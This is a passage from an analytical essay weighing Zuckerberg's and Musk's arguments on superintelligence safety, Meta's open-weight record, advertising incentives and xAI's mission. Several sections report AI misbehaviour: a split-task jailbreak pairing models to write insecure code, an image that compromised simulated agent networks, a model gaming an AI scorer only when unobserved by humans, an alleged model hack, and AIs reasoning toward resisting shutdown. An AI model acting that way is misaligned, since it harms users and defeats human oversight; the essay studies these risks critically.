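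He also offers several reasons to think that attempts would be few or would fail. One is that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is decent evidence that few people want to cause such harm, but weaker evidence about whether those who try would succeed. Most people who wanted to cause it in those decades lacked the skill, which the AI would supply.

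He also argues that defenders will have more computing power, and sometimes better models, than attackers. That should help where defence mostly requires thinking, such as finding a software flaw or noticing a suspicious pattern of orders. It helps less with a virus that is already spreading. Suppose infections start at 10 and double every four days, and a vaccine takes 60 days to design, test and manufacture, including a week for the design. There will be about 330,000 infections when the vaccine is ready. If vast computing power cuts the design to an hour, there will be about 97,000, which is far fewer but still an epidemic. Zuckerberg sees part of this problem, since he wants regulators to test and approve treatments faster.

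His best reply is that a recipe is useless without ingredients and equipment, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge. If controls stopped 99 attempts in 100, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from one to 0.01 without restricting anyone's agent. But governments would impose these controls on everybody, so the protection wouldn't come from agents checking one another. The controls also wouldn't stop an attack that consists entirely of code.

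If harmful examples begin to appear, Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy. The change may come too late for an open model, because nobody can recall it once its weights are released.

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. There was a brutal peace while one family had all the dragons, then a ruinous civil war once two sides had them. Nobody in the story proposes giving everyone a dragon to make the realm safe. The comparison leaves out most of what makes AI worth having, such as its ability to teach people languages. But it does fit abilities that are much better for attack than for defence, and Zuckerberg's third premise looks false for those.

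### Problems that nobody's agent has to solve

Hammond and colleagues give a good deal of attention to harm that can occur without bad intentions. They write that even capable agents, each loyal to its own user, can together produce disastrous results, including when the users want nearly the same thing.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, and a thousand would make booking useless. Restaurants, like many other institutions, depend on most people not bothering to do such things. Courts might also be overwhelmed if a superintelligent lawyer made it almost free to sue.

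Banks depend on this too. A bank lends out its customers' deposits for years, which is safe as long as most customers leave their money where it is. Suppose a million savers have agents that look for the best interest rate every morning, and one day a rival bank offers slightly more. If all the agents move their deposits within the hour, the bank must sell its loans quickly, probably at a loss, and may fail even though it was sound that morning. Every agent did what its user wanted, and one that held back to protect the banking system might have left its user last in line to withdraw.

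Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents restrain themselves in such situations. In their benchmark GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But greater intelligence alone might not help, because taking more can be the smart choice for each agent when the others show no restraint.

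Agents can also fail to check one another because they work together when they shouldn't. Zuckerberg would like several leading labs to build models with different values as a further check. An experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), also in the survey, shows how such differences can help an attacker instead. The researchers tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was skilled enough but tended to refuse, whereas a copy of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards bypassed was willing but less skilled. Models working alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task and Llama the plainly harmful parts, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

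If nearly everyone's agent instead runs on the same model, a trick that fools one agent will probably fool the rest, and agents that all fail together can't keep each other in check. Gu and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million agents and found that a single doctored image could spread through routine exchanges until it had compromised them all. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent passes the image to one new agent per round, the image reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds and a billion in about 30.

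Hammond and colleagues expect AI to help settle some conflicts by searching through more possible compromises than people could, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. They also suggest remedies, such as identity tags for agents, ways to undo an agent's actions and clearer rules about who is liable for harm. But they expect private companies to supply too few of these remedies without common rules, so someone other than the users' agents would have to make sure they are provided.

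### Losing influence with a loyal agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. By its figures, wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work instead, firms and governments would need people less, and people would lose much of their influence. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind firms that didn't, so people would hand over decisions one at a time.

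Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before at the old prices, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 6%. If they need land or electricity that data centres also want, they are bidding against buyers who control the other 94%. Kulveit and colleagues accept that government payments or ownership of capital could keep people comfortable, perhaps rich. They call this *relative disempowerment*, because people would still lose most of their say over what the economy is for. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer afford necessities.

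A loyal personal agent helps less with this than one might hope. It can write an excellent letter to a minister, but a minister whose budget comes from taxing AI companies has less reason to care about the letter. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent the problem, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Aguirre makes a similar charge against Meta, telling Chan and Ortutay that its path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment".

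Zuckerberg would reply that personal superintelligence is supposed to prevent this. He expects agents to make individuals more capable at least as fast as automation displaces them, with small groups of people running companies of significant size. If that happens, people will stay economically important and the argument will be much weaker. The wage share stayed stable through a century of new machinery, which is some evidence for his view. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to do the thinking, while AI may replace the thinking too.

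Later papers have examined the theory of gradual disempowerment itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintended risk with many agents and no single decisive cause, in which small disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a catastrophe. Much of the remedy would then have to come after the models are built, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This weakens the argument that agents will check one another, because there may be no offending agent to check. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical of the theory. It questions the mechanisms in two such accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that theories of this type assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. That is a fair objection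 to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it does less to support Zuckerberg's position because he makes the same assumption.

### An AI that improves itself

The hardest case for a balance of power is an AI that gets better at improving itself, which Zuckerberg openly acknowledges. He imagines that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh all other AIs combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

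Keeping most compute for people's own goals, as he proposes, might not prevent this, even in his own example. Suppose people direct 80 of the world's 100 units of compute and the self-improving AI directs 20. If the AI becomes 100 times as efficient, its 20 units do the work of 2,000, which is 25 times what people have. At that efficiency, people stay ahead only if the AI directs less than about 1% of the compute.

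Giving people's agents the same improvements would let their 80 units do the work of 8,000 and restore the ratio of 4 to 1 in people's favour, but improvements take time to test and release. If the AI directs a share *s* of the compute and people receive each improvement one month late, people stay ahead only while the AI's efficiency grows by less than a factor of (1 − *s*)/*s* each month. For a share of 20% that factor is 4, so an AI that became ten times as efficient in a month would be ahead until the next release, and perhaps permanently, depending on how it used that time. The AI would also have designed the improvements used by the agents meant to keep it in check.

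Zuckerberg also suggests that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time, so their systems could check each other, although he doubts that anyone can count on such systems to be benevolent. He wants every lab to monitor its system's goals and to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour.

A month later, in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Musk expressed support. Zuckerberg declined, saying that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He cited the "significant liability" companies face and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without asking anyone else to wait.

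This is hard to reconcile with his view in August that a lab which holds back self-improvement will fall behind, and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. If he was right then, a careful lab that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage and may change little, which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement. Meta deserves credit for delaying Muse, but holding back a consumer product is much easier than holding back self-improvement while rivals continue. Liability also has limits, since a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

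### What a billion satisfied users would show

Zuckerberg is also confident because, he argues, billions of people will use personal agents only if somebody has solved alignment. But users can't check much of an agent's work, so their trust is weak evidence of alignment, especially when failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task in 10 million. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a day for ten years will give it 73,000 tasks and have less than a 1% chance of experiencing a serious failure. Nearly everyone will be satisfied and recommend the agent to friends, but with a billion users there will be 2,000 serious failures every day.

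User satisfaction is also little evidence about harm to other people, since the thousand would-be mass murderers in the earlier calculation might be very satisfied with their agents.

Good behaviour towards people also doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards other AIs, on which the third premise depends. Hammond and colleagues trained a Meta model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of tricking language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring, but never when told that a human would, so testing only its behaviour towards people would have missed the problem. The model was small and old, and the researchers had more or less shown it the trick, so the 4% is weak evidence of how often today's agents would cheat.

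In September, Zuckerberg made a more modest claim in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He wrote, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," and inferred that labs have a strong incentive to do better. This claim is much more defensible, because companies do have a reason to fix the faults that their customers notice.

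### Safer than what?

Even if all three premises were true, they would show at most that many superintelligences are safer than one. Zuckerberg would have to compare wide distribution with the alternatives to show that it is the *safest* course. Aguirre wants governments to pause the most advanced development and favour AI tools that people can control, so that nobody has a superintelligence, at least for now. Newton wants much more caution before more people get access to systems that their makers can't reliably restrain even in tests. He notes that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had signed a call for the US government to prepare ways of slowing development. Zuckerberg objects to delay mainly because foreign rivals might overtake American labs. That worry is serious, but it concerns which country leads, and it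 wouldn't apply to a pause that the rivals had joined.

Some people outside Meta also defend wide distribution. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI is important for protection when AI can hack voting systems or the systems that pay out benefits. This is the same cybersecurity argument, and it is strongest for people whose software nobody else will defend. Lane thinks Zuckerberg is right about open source but wants as much competition as possible, because only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's systems, open or not.

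Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal, according to Shimabukuro (2026), whose article Claude helped to write. But he distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's servers under Meta's licences, users may be able to check one another, but none of them can check Meta. Open weights would partly answer Goertzel, since people could run their agents elsewhere, but the dangerous abilities could then no longer be withdrawn. Zuckerberg's promise that Meta's independent directors will review each release is another answer, though it relies on a board rather than personal agents to do the checking.

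## How Meta's conduct compares with its promise

Meta's promise about open weights is the easiest of its promises to check, because people either can download a model or they can't. Meta stopped releasing open models in the spring of 2026, and that August Zuckerberg wrote that it would soon "resume releasing some open source models".

### From Llama to Muse

Meta earned its reputation for openness with Llama, a family of language models that it began releasing in February 2023, at first only to researchers. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that let most businesses use it for free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission. A year later Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. But in July 2025, in the letter that announced personal superintelligence, he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what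 it released openly.

By then, critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data included the answers to benchmark tests, which would have inflated its scores. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then reorganised its AI labs, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The first result was Muse Spark, which Kahn reported in April 2026 in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta kept the model's weights closed, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

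In July, Meta began selling developers access to the next version, the first time it had charged businesses for one of its models, as Quartz (2026) reported. Meta returned to releasing open weights in August.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Free for most businesses |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Proprietary |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid access for developers |
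| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first | Paid access for developers |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open | Muse Model License |
| By 21 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Proprietary |

Muse Glimmer is a small model, with 30 billion parameters, or weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private work on a user's own machine. Its Apache 2.0 licence, a standard one, lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) preferred it to the "janky Llama licenses of old". In Meta's own tests, Glimmer mostly beat Qwen3.6, a Chinese open model of about the same size. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka reported that Glimmer came slightly behind Qwen3.6 on an independent index, but was still glad to see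 Meta releasing weights again.

The larger promise concerned Muse Spark 1.2. Meta launched it with closed weights and committed to opening them five days later, as Patience noted in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Meta took a little over nine weeks to open them. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model under a new name.

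Meta presents the release as giving people the freedom to run an advanced model at home. The model has 816 billion parameters, so it takes up 816 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Meta suggests running it at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, far more than most households own. But several cloud companies also offer the model, so a person or small firm can use it without depending on Meta's servers.

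Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay or do without. Open source normally means that anyone may use the software for any purpose, so the model is better described as open-weight. Meta had promised only open weights for this model, and it released them.

Meta's most advanced model, Muse Wonder, is still closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep it proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons. This doesn't break Zuckerberg's promise, because he promised only "some" open models. Meta has also launched Muse Wonder as a product, so it has avoided what he called the most dangerous scenario, in which labs train powerful models and keep them "for themselves".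 But people can use Muse Wonder only on Meta's terms, just as OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms for using their best models.

### What the directors can do

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and the company reports that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but it can't recall the weights if that report alarms people. In its announcement, Meta also encourages developers to retrain the model for their own purposes, and retraining is a common way to remove safety training.

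Somebody therefore has to make a good decision before the release, which is why Zuckerberg has assigned reviews to Meta's independent directors. In Meta's August essay he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He doesn't say who drafts the safety criteria that the directors approve, or whether a bad review stops a release or is only recorded. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention the directors, so readers can't tell whether, or how thoroughly, they reviewed it.

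According to Fortune, Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes but owns only 13% of the company, so he can choose the directors. He has the extra votes because of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta had 100 shares and his 13 all carried ten votes, he would have 130 votes against 87 for everybody else, or about 60% of the total. The other shareholders together could not elect a director he opposed or keep one he wanted to replace. Under stock exchange rules, "independent" means roughly that a director doesn't work for the company or have significant business with it, so a director who depends on Zuckerberg for her seat can still qualify.

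The review is still better than none. Directors can ask for evidence that a chief executive in a hurry might not have requested, and a director's resignation over safety would be very embarrassing for him. Zuckerberg also fairly points out that the heads of all the leading labs have extensive authority over releases, and he urges the other labs to adopt a similar review. But Meta's directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, whereas OpenAI's must consider only its mission in safety decisions.

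A review at release also comes too late for anything that happens in training or testing. Chan and Ortutay reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. An AI that improves itself, the case that worries Zuckerberg most, could become dangerous even if Meta never released it.

### Who pays for a free agent

Instagram is free to use because advertisers pay for it. Businesses bid to show an advertisement, and they bid more when Meta can predict who is likely to buy, so everything Meta learns about a person's interests is worth money. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that advertising revenue lets Meta subsidise its AI models, an advantage over labs that depend on subscriptions and developers' fees. If Meta gives billions of people a free agent, advertising will probably have paid for much of it, even if the agent shows no advertisements.

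The worry is that the agent will also supply Meta with information for personalising what people see, as the company's older assistant, Meta AI, already does. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and advertisements shown to them. In the company's example, somebody who chats about hiking might start to see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics in this way.

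Meta has made a different promise about Muse, which has no advertising. The company says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. Constantin observes that until the private mode arrives, this is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could change that policy with an announcement. People had been using Meta AI for two years before their conversations began to influence the advertisements they saw.

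Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes the agent as "safe, secure, private". Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, so one person's agent can't reach another's. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. Meta says it stores passwords and card details where Muse can't see them. These measures should help protect users against thieves and the agent's own mistakes, but they don't prevent Meta from seeing users' data. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that some experts had privacy concerns about the app's features.

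Muse Confidential VM is the version that would keep users' data private from Meta. At the September launch, Meta expected it later in the year. Zuckerberg still described it as forthcoming on the October earnings call, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. So Meta released the agent before the privacy protection that was supposed to make it trustworthy. Glimmer is already a partial substitute for people with a good computer, because it runs entirely at home and needn't send anything to Meta, but it is much less capable than the models on Meta's servers.

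Meta may also use Muse conversations to train future models unless users opt out. It offers developers a more explicit trade. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a cheap "contributor" tier, whose customers let Meta train on whatever they send and receive. A developer who sends 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and gets back 20 million pays $210 on the standard tier and $14 on the contributor tier, so Meta in effect gives a $196 discount for the right to learn from the exchange. The developer knows the price, while a Muse user who never finds the opt-out gives up the same kind of information without seeing one.

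### The agent's commission

*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta also plans to earn money from Muse without advertisements, by charging businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale. This fee matters more for the agent's loyalty to its user than an advertisement would, because she can recognise and ignore an advertisement but has asked the agent to choose for her.

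Suppose the fee is 5% and her kettle breaks. Meta would earn 20 cents if Muse found her a $4 replacement switch and $3 if it found her a $60 kettle. Charging every shop the same percentage would give Meta no reason to favour one shop over another, but Meta would still earn more when she buys something expensive, and nothing when the best advice is to borrow her sister's kettle. This is not evidence that Muse steers anyone. Meta could forbid its engineers to let fees influence the agent's choices, and has a good commercial reason to, since people who felt cheated might leave.

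The pressure depends on how much Meta wants to earn this way. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more per user than the company's apps. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg put the apps' figure at a few hundred dollars a year. At a 5% fee, Meta would earn $300 a year from a person who spent $6,000 through the agent. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so they could be worth roughly as much to Meta as an Instagram user without buying anything through the agent. But Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people, and it needs those users to shop through it.

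### Ten million users

Muse has grown quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. The research firm Sensor Tower made a similar estimate. Zuckerberg said about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse were using it daily. A few weeks after the launch, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people were giving the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

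These are good numbers for a new product, but 10 million is 1% of a billion, and Meta promises to serve billions. It says it is building the capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. Meta already offers a free version, so it has made a real start on giving people access.

Zuckerberg also takes the numbers as a sign of trust. People connect Muse to their email and calendars, and many of those who shop with it spend over $200 per purchase on average. They do seem to trust it, but that doesn't show whether it deserves their trust. An outside researcher could test part of that question cheaply by giving Muse 500 shopping tasks, each with a best answer that independent experts had agreed on beforehand, and recording how often it chose something worse. Repeating the test after the fees begin would show whether its mistakes had started to cost users more and earn Meta more.

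Meta's history is a reason to want such a test. Newton recalls in Platformer that Zuckerberg also promised democratic empowerment when promoting Facebook, which billions of people joined. Meta has now been designated a public nuisance in New Mexico over dangers to children, and four states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties for related failures. Daly is reminded of the metaverse, Zuckerberg's earlier plan for people to work and socialise in virtual worlds, which he also presented as imminent. Unlike the metaverse, Muse is evidently something millions of people want to use.

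### Richland Parish

Meta's promise extends to people who live near its data centres, even if they never use its agent. Zuckerberg writes that communities "must benefit significantly from each project", and his main example is Richland Parish, Louisiana (a parish is equivalent to a county). Teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year because Meta's investment had raised tax revenue. He adds that the local superintendent told Meta teachers were moving there from across the country. Meta also builds its own power generation where it invests, which he says keeps local electricity prices low.

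Newton compares this with an investigation by Eli Tan and Maureen Farrell of the *New York Times* into the $50 billion data centre, which will eventually cover about six square miles and may use seven times as much energy as New Orleans. Tan and Farrell found that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements, a rushed timeline and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks. State officials held no public meeting before announcing the deal.

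Both accounts can be true. A $50,000 bonus is life-changing for a teacher, and $10 billion would pay for 200,000 such bonuses. That comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Louisiana would never have collected the full $10 billion if the company had built in another state. But it is still relevant, because if Meta would have come for a smaller tax break, Louisiana could have spent the difference on schools in every parish.

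The secrecy is harder to reconcile with Meta's mission. Companies often hide their interest in a site so that land prices don't jump, which is sensible while they are buying the land but a poor reason to deny residents a public meeting before the state commits to the deal. Zuckerberg says superintelligence should let people decide what matters in their own lives. Meta treated the residents of Richland Parish as beneficiaries but gave them very little say in whether they wanted what it was offering.

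### Spending on the rules

The balance of power Zuckerberg describes includes people acting as a check on businesses, and they do much of that through the laws their representatives pass. Meta has created four political action committees, which raise money and spend it on elections, to fight state-level regulation of AI. Newton reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026, partly to support lawmakers who would permit new data centres despite strong public opposition.

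If Zuckerberg wants power to shift from institutions to individuals, Meta's election spending works against that goal, because a company with $65 million has far more influence over a legislator than a voter with a free AI agent. There is still a respectable argument for Meta's position. Fifty sets of state rules could be expensive to follow, especially for small developers, and a bad state law can do harm well beyond that state's borders. Companies in other industries also spend money on elections.

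Critics suspect the whole philosophy serves Meta. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future he envisions as "primarily good for Meta". Newton finds a commercial interest behind each of the policy proposals. Faster construction of data centres would help Meta sell computing power, and looser rules on training data would help it against writers and artists suing over the use of their work. Zuckerberg also wants to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, which would let Meta learn from its rivals' models.

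Meta may profit from open models, but that doesn't refute the argument that they make software safer, and anyone can examine the security record of open software without trusting Zuckerberg. Newton's arguments should also be judged on their merits, even though his fiancé works for a competitor of Meta. Motive matters more where readers have to take the company's word. People outside Meta can't easily verify that Muse's conversations stay out of the advertising systems, and Meta would profit from using them.

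Self-interest can even make a promise more credible while the interest lasts. Patience interprets Meta's open models as a way for the company to reach people through hardware it doesn't control. If he is right, Meta has a lasting reason to release models that run on other companies' computers. It has a weaker reason to give away a model that customers would pay for, and so far it has not given Muse Wonder away.

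## Understanding the universe: xAI's purpose and its argument about safety

Meta plans for an AI to take its goals from the person who uses it, whereas Elon Musk wants xAI's models to have their own goal of understanding the universe. He also thinks this goal would keep people safe, because an AI that wanted to understand everything would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Musk is therefore relying on xAI's mission as his plan for alignment, which could fail even if the mission is worthwhile.

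### Who does the understanding

Two days after announcing xAI in July 2023, Musk and his staff explained the company in a live audio discussion on Twitter. In *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens,'* McBride and Metz (2023) quoted him as wanting "a good AGI with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". He then restated the mission as "What the hell is really going on?" Neither version specifies who would benefit from the answer or who would know it.

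When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk wrote that the combined company would build "a sentient sun" to understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness" beyond Earth (reported in Gerut (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The newsletter item *xAI Blasts Off* treats the sentient sun as a fanciful description of highly advanced AI, which is probably right. But a sentient being can feel or experience things, so taken literally, the phrase may mean that the AI is one of the beings the company exists to serve, as well as a tool for finding things out.

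The third wording comes from the prospectus for SpaceX's initial public offering, first filed in May 2026. It attributes to Musk a mission to "enable humanity to understand the universe".

The three differ in an extreme case. Suppose the last human dies in 2090. In 2100 an AI works out a complete and correct physics that no human could have followed, and it goes on thinking alone.

| Date | Wording | Has the mission succeeded? |
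|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | "understand the universe" | Yes |
| February 2026 | "extend the light of consciousness" | Yes, if the AI is conscious |
| May 2026 | "enable humanity to understand the universe" | No |

The newest wording hasn't replaced the others, so it doesn't show that the mission has become more humane. A few paragraphs before the sentence about humanity, SpaceX says the whole company's mission is to make life multiplanetary, understand the true nature of the universe and extend the light of consciousness, without mentioning people. The company also hopes that AI infrastructure in space will improve "the daily lives of all humans", which is a common kind of claim to benefit everyone.

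Musk's interviews are no more consistent. In a late 2025 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the point was to "increase our understanding", where "our" presumably means people. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most future intelligence will be AI, and that it is good as long as intelligence continues, "ideally" including human intelligence. Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AIs on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk said "Yeah", then added that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

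Judging by most of these statements, Musk wants intelligence and consciousness to spread and strongly hopes that humanity will be part of it. That is a weaker commitment to people than OpenAI's. The most reassuring wording is in the prospectus, which SpaceX wrote for investors.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares that June. Musk controlled all three companies. On 6 July the AI division took the name SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), though xAI is still the more familiar name.

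The merger gave xAI a richer parent company. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while the segment that sells Starlink satellite internet made $4.4 billion. In effect, Starlink's customers are helping to fund xAI's attempt to understand the universe. The merger also left Musk firmly in charge, because his special shares carry ten votes each and the holders of those shares elect a majority of the board.

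### Why a curious AI might keep people

Musk argued in the 2023 discussion and in a later follow-up that a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He called this the best thing he could come up with. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted both statements at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) before criticising them. Musk repeated the argument to Patel in more detail, and in July 2026 he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that a curious, truth-seeking AI would "foster humanity".

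With the 2026 additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will become far too intelligent for people to control, so what it does will depend on its own values.
2. An AI that wants to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it, including people.
3. A universe with humanity is more interesting than one without.
4. So such an AI will preserve humanity and want to see it grow.

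Musk presents this as a matter of probabilities. He told Patel that Grok might not follow its mission, but that trying to give it the right mission is better than not trying.

Musk prefers curiosity to explicit moral rules because anyone who programs morality has to ask "whose morality". Zuckerberg has the same worry, but he would let each user supply the values, whereas Musk looks for one value that hardly anybody would object to. Alexander is quite sympathetic to Musk's concern. He points out that people once thought slavery acceptable, and that an AI with exactly today's values could prevent further moral progress. But Musk is also making a choice about values when he chooses curiosity over kindness.

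Musk's other reason is the *Waluigi effect*, the idea that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what the exact opposite would be, so that a small disturbance could flip it. The name comes from a Nintendo villain who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. Alexander found little evidence of this effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he tried to coax it into praising Hitler, it refused. If such flips were easy, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer boring things, such as moon dust, to interesting ones, such as cities.

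### Interesting compared with what?

Musk likes to compare Earth with Mars, which he loves but finds "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks. Patel objected that rocks are the wrong comparison, because an AI that could rearrange the Earth's atoms might use them to make something more interesting than people.

Musk gave a better answer to this than his remark about rocks. He said that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching people. Astronomy supports his point about how little an AI would gain. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would gain almost nothing by taking our share. Even a mild interest in humanity might therefore be enough to protect us.

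That holds only for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest, and until such satellites are common, AI will run on the same land and electricity that people use. Musk's own premises make the competition worse. He told Patel that to understand the universe "you have to exist", and that one would want to increase the amount of intelligence in it. An AI that reasoned this way would have grounds to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and to take power stations for its own thinking. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as energy, computing power and their own survival.

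The AI also doesn't have to choose between people and identical robots. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asks why an AI bored by identical robots wouldn't just make them different from one another. He also points to an ambiguity in the mission. If the aim is only that some mind should understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

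An AI could also keep most of the information about humanity without keeping most people alive. A pollster estimating the share of humanity with some trait to within a tenth of a percentage point needs a random sample of about a million. Surveying the other eight billion would barely improve the estimate. Alexander thinks a curious superintelligence might scan everybody once and then run simulations that need little computing power, without caring whether the simulated people were conscious. Musk can reply that he means curiosity about how a whole civilisation unfolds, which no sample can reproduce. That reply is fair if the AI's curiosity is of that kind.

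The AI might also lose interest in humanity over time. Suppose watching humanity teaches it 100 new things in the first century and half as many in each century after that, while covering the Earth with scientific instruments would teach it 10 new things every century. Watching humanity would teach it more for the first four centuries, but only about 6 things in the fifth. The decline could be slower, since people keep inventing things and might never run out of surprises. But they would have to keep surprising something that Musk expects to be vastly more intelligent than they are.

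Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that happy, healthy and free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. They are more confident of this than anyone's knowledge of superintelligence can justify. Still, Musk's argument requires humanity to be the best use of the Earth by the AI's standards, or close enough that replacing it isn't worth the trouble, and being "more interesting than rocks" falls far short of that.

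### The zoo and the laboratory

Even an AI that kept everybody alive might not treat them well. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

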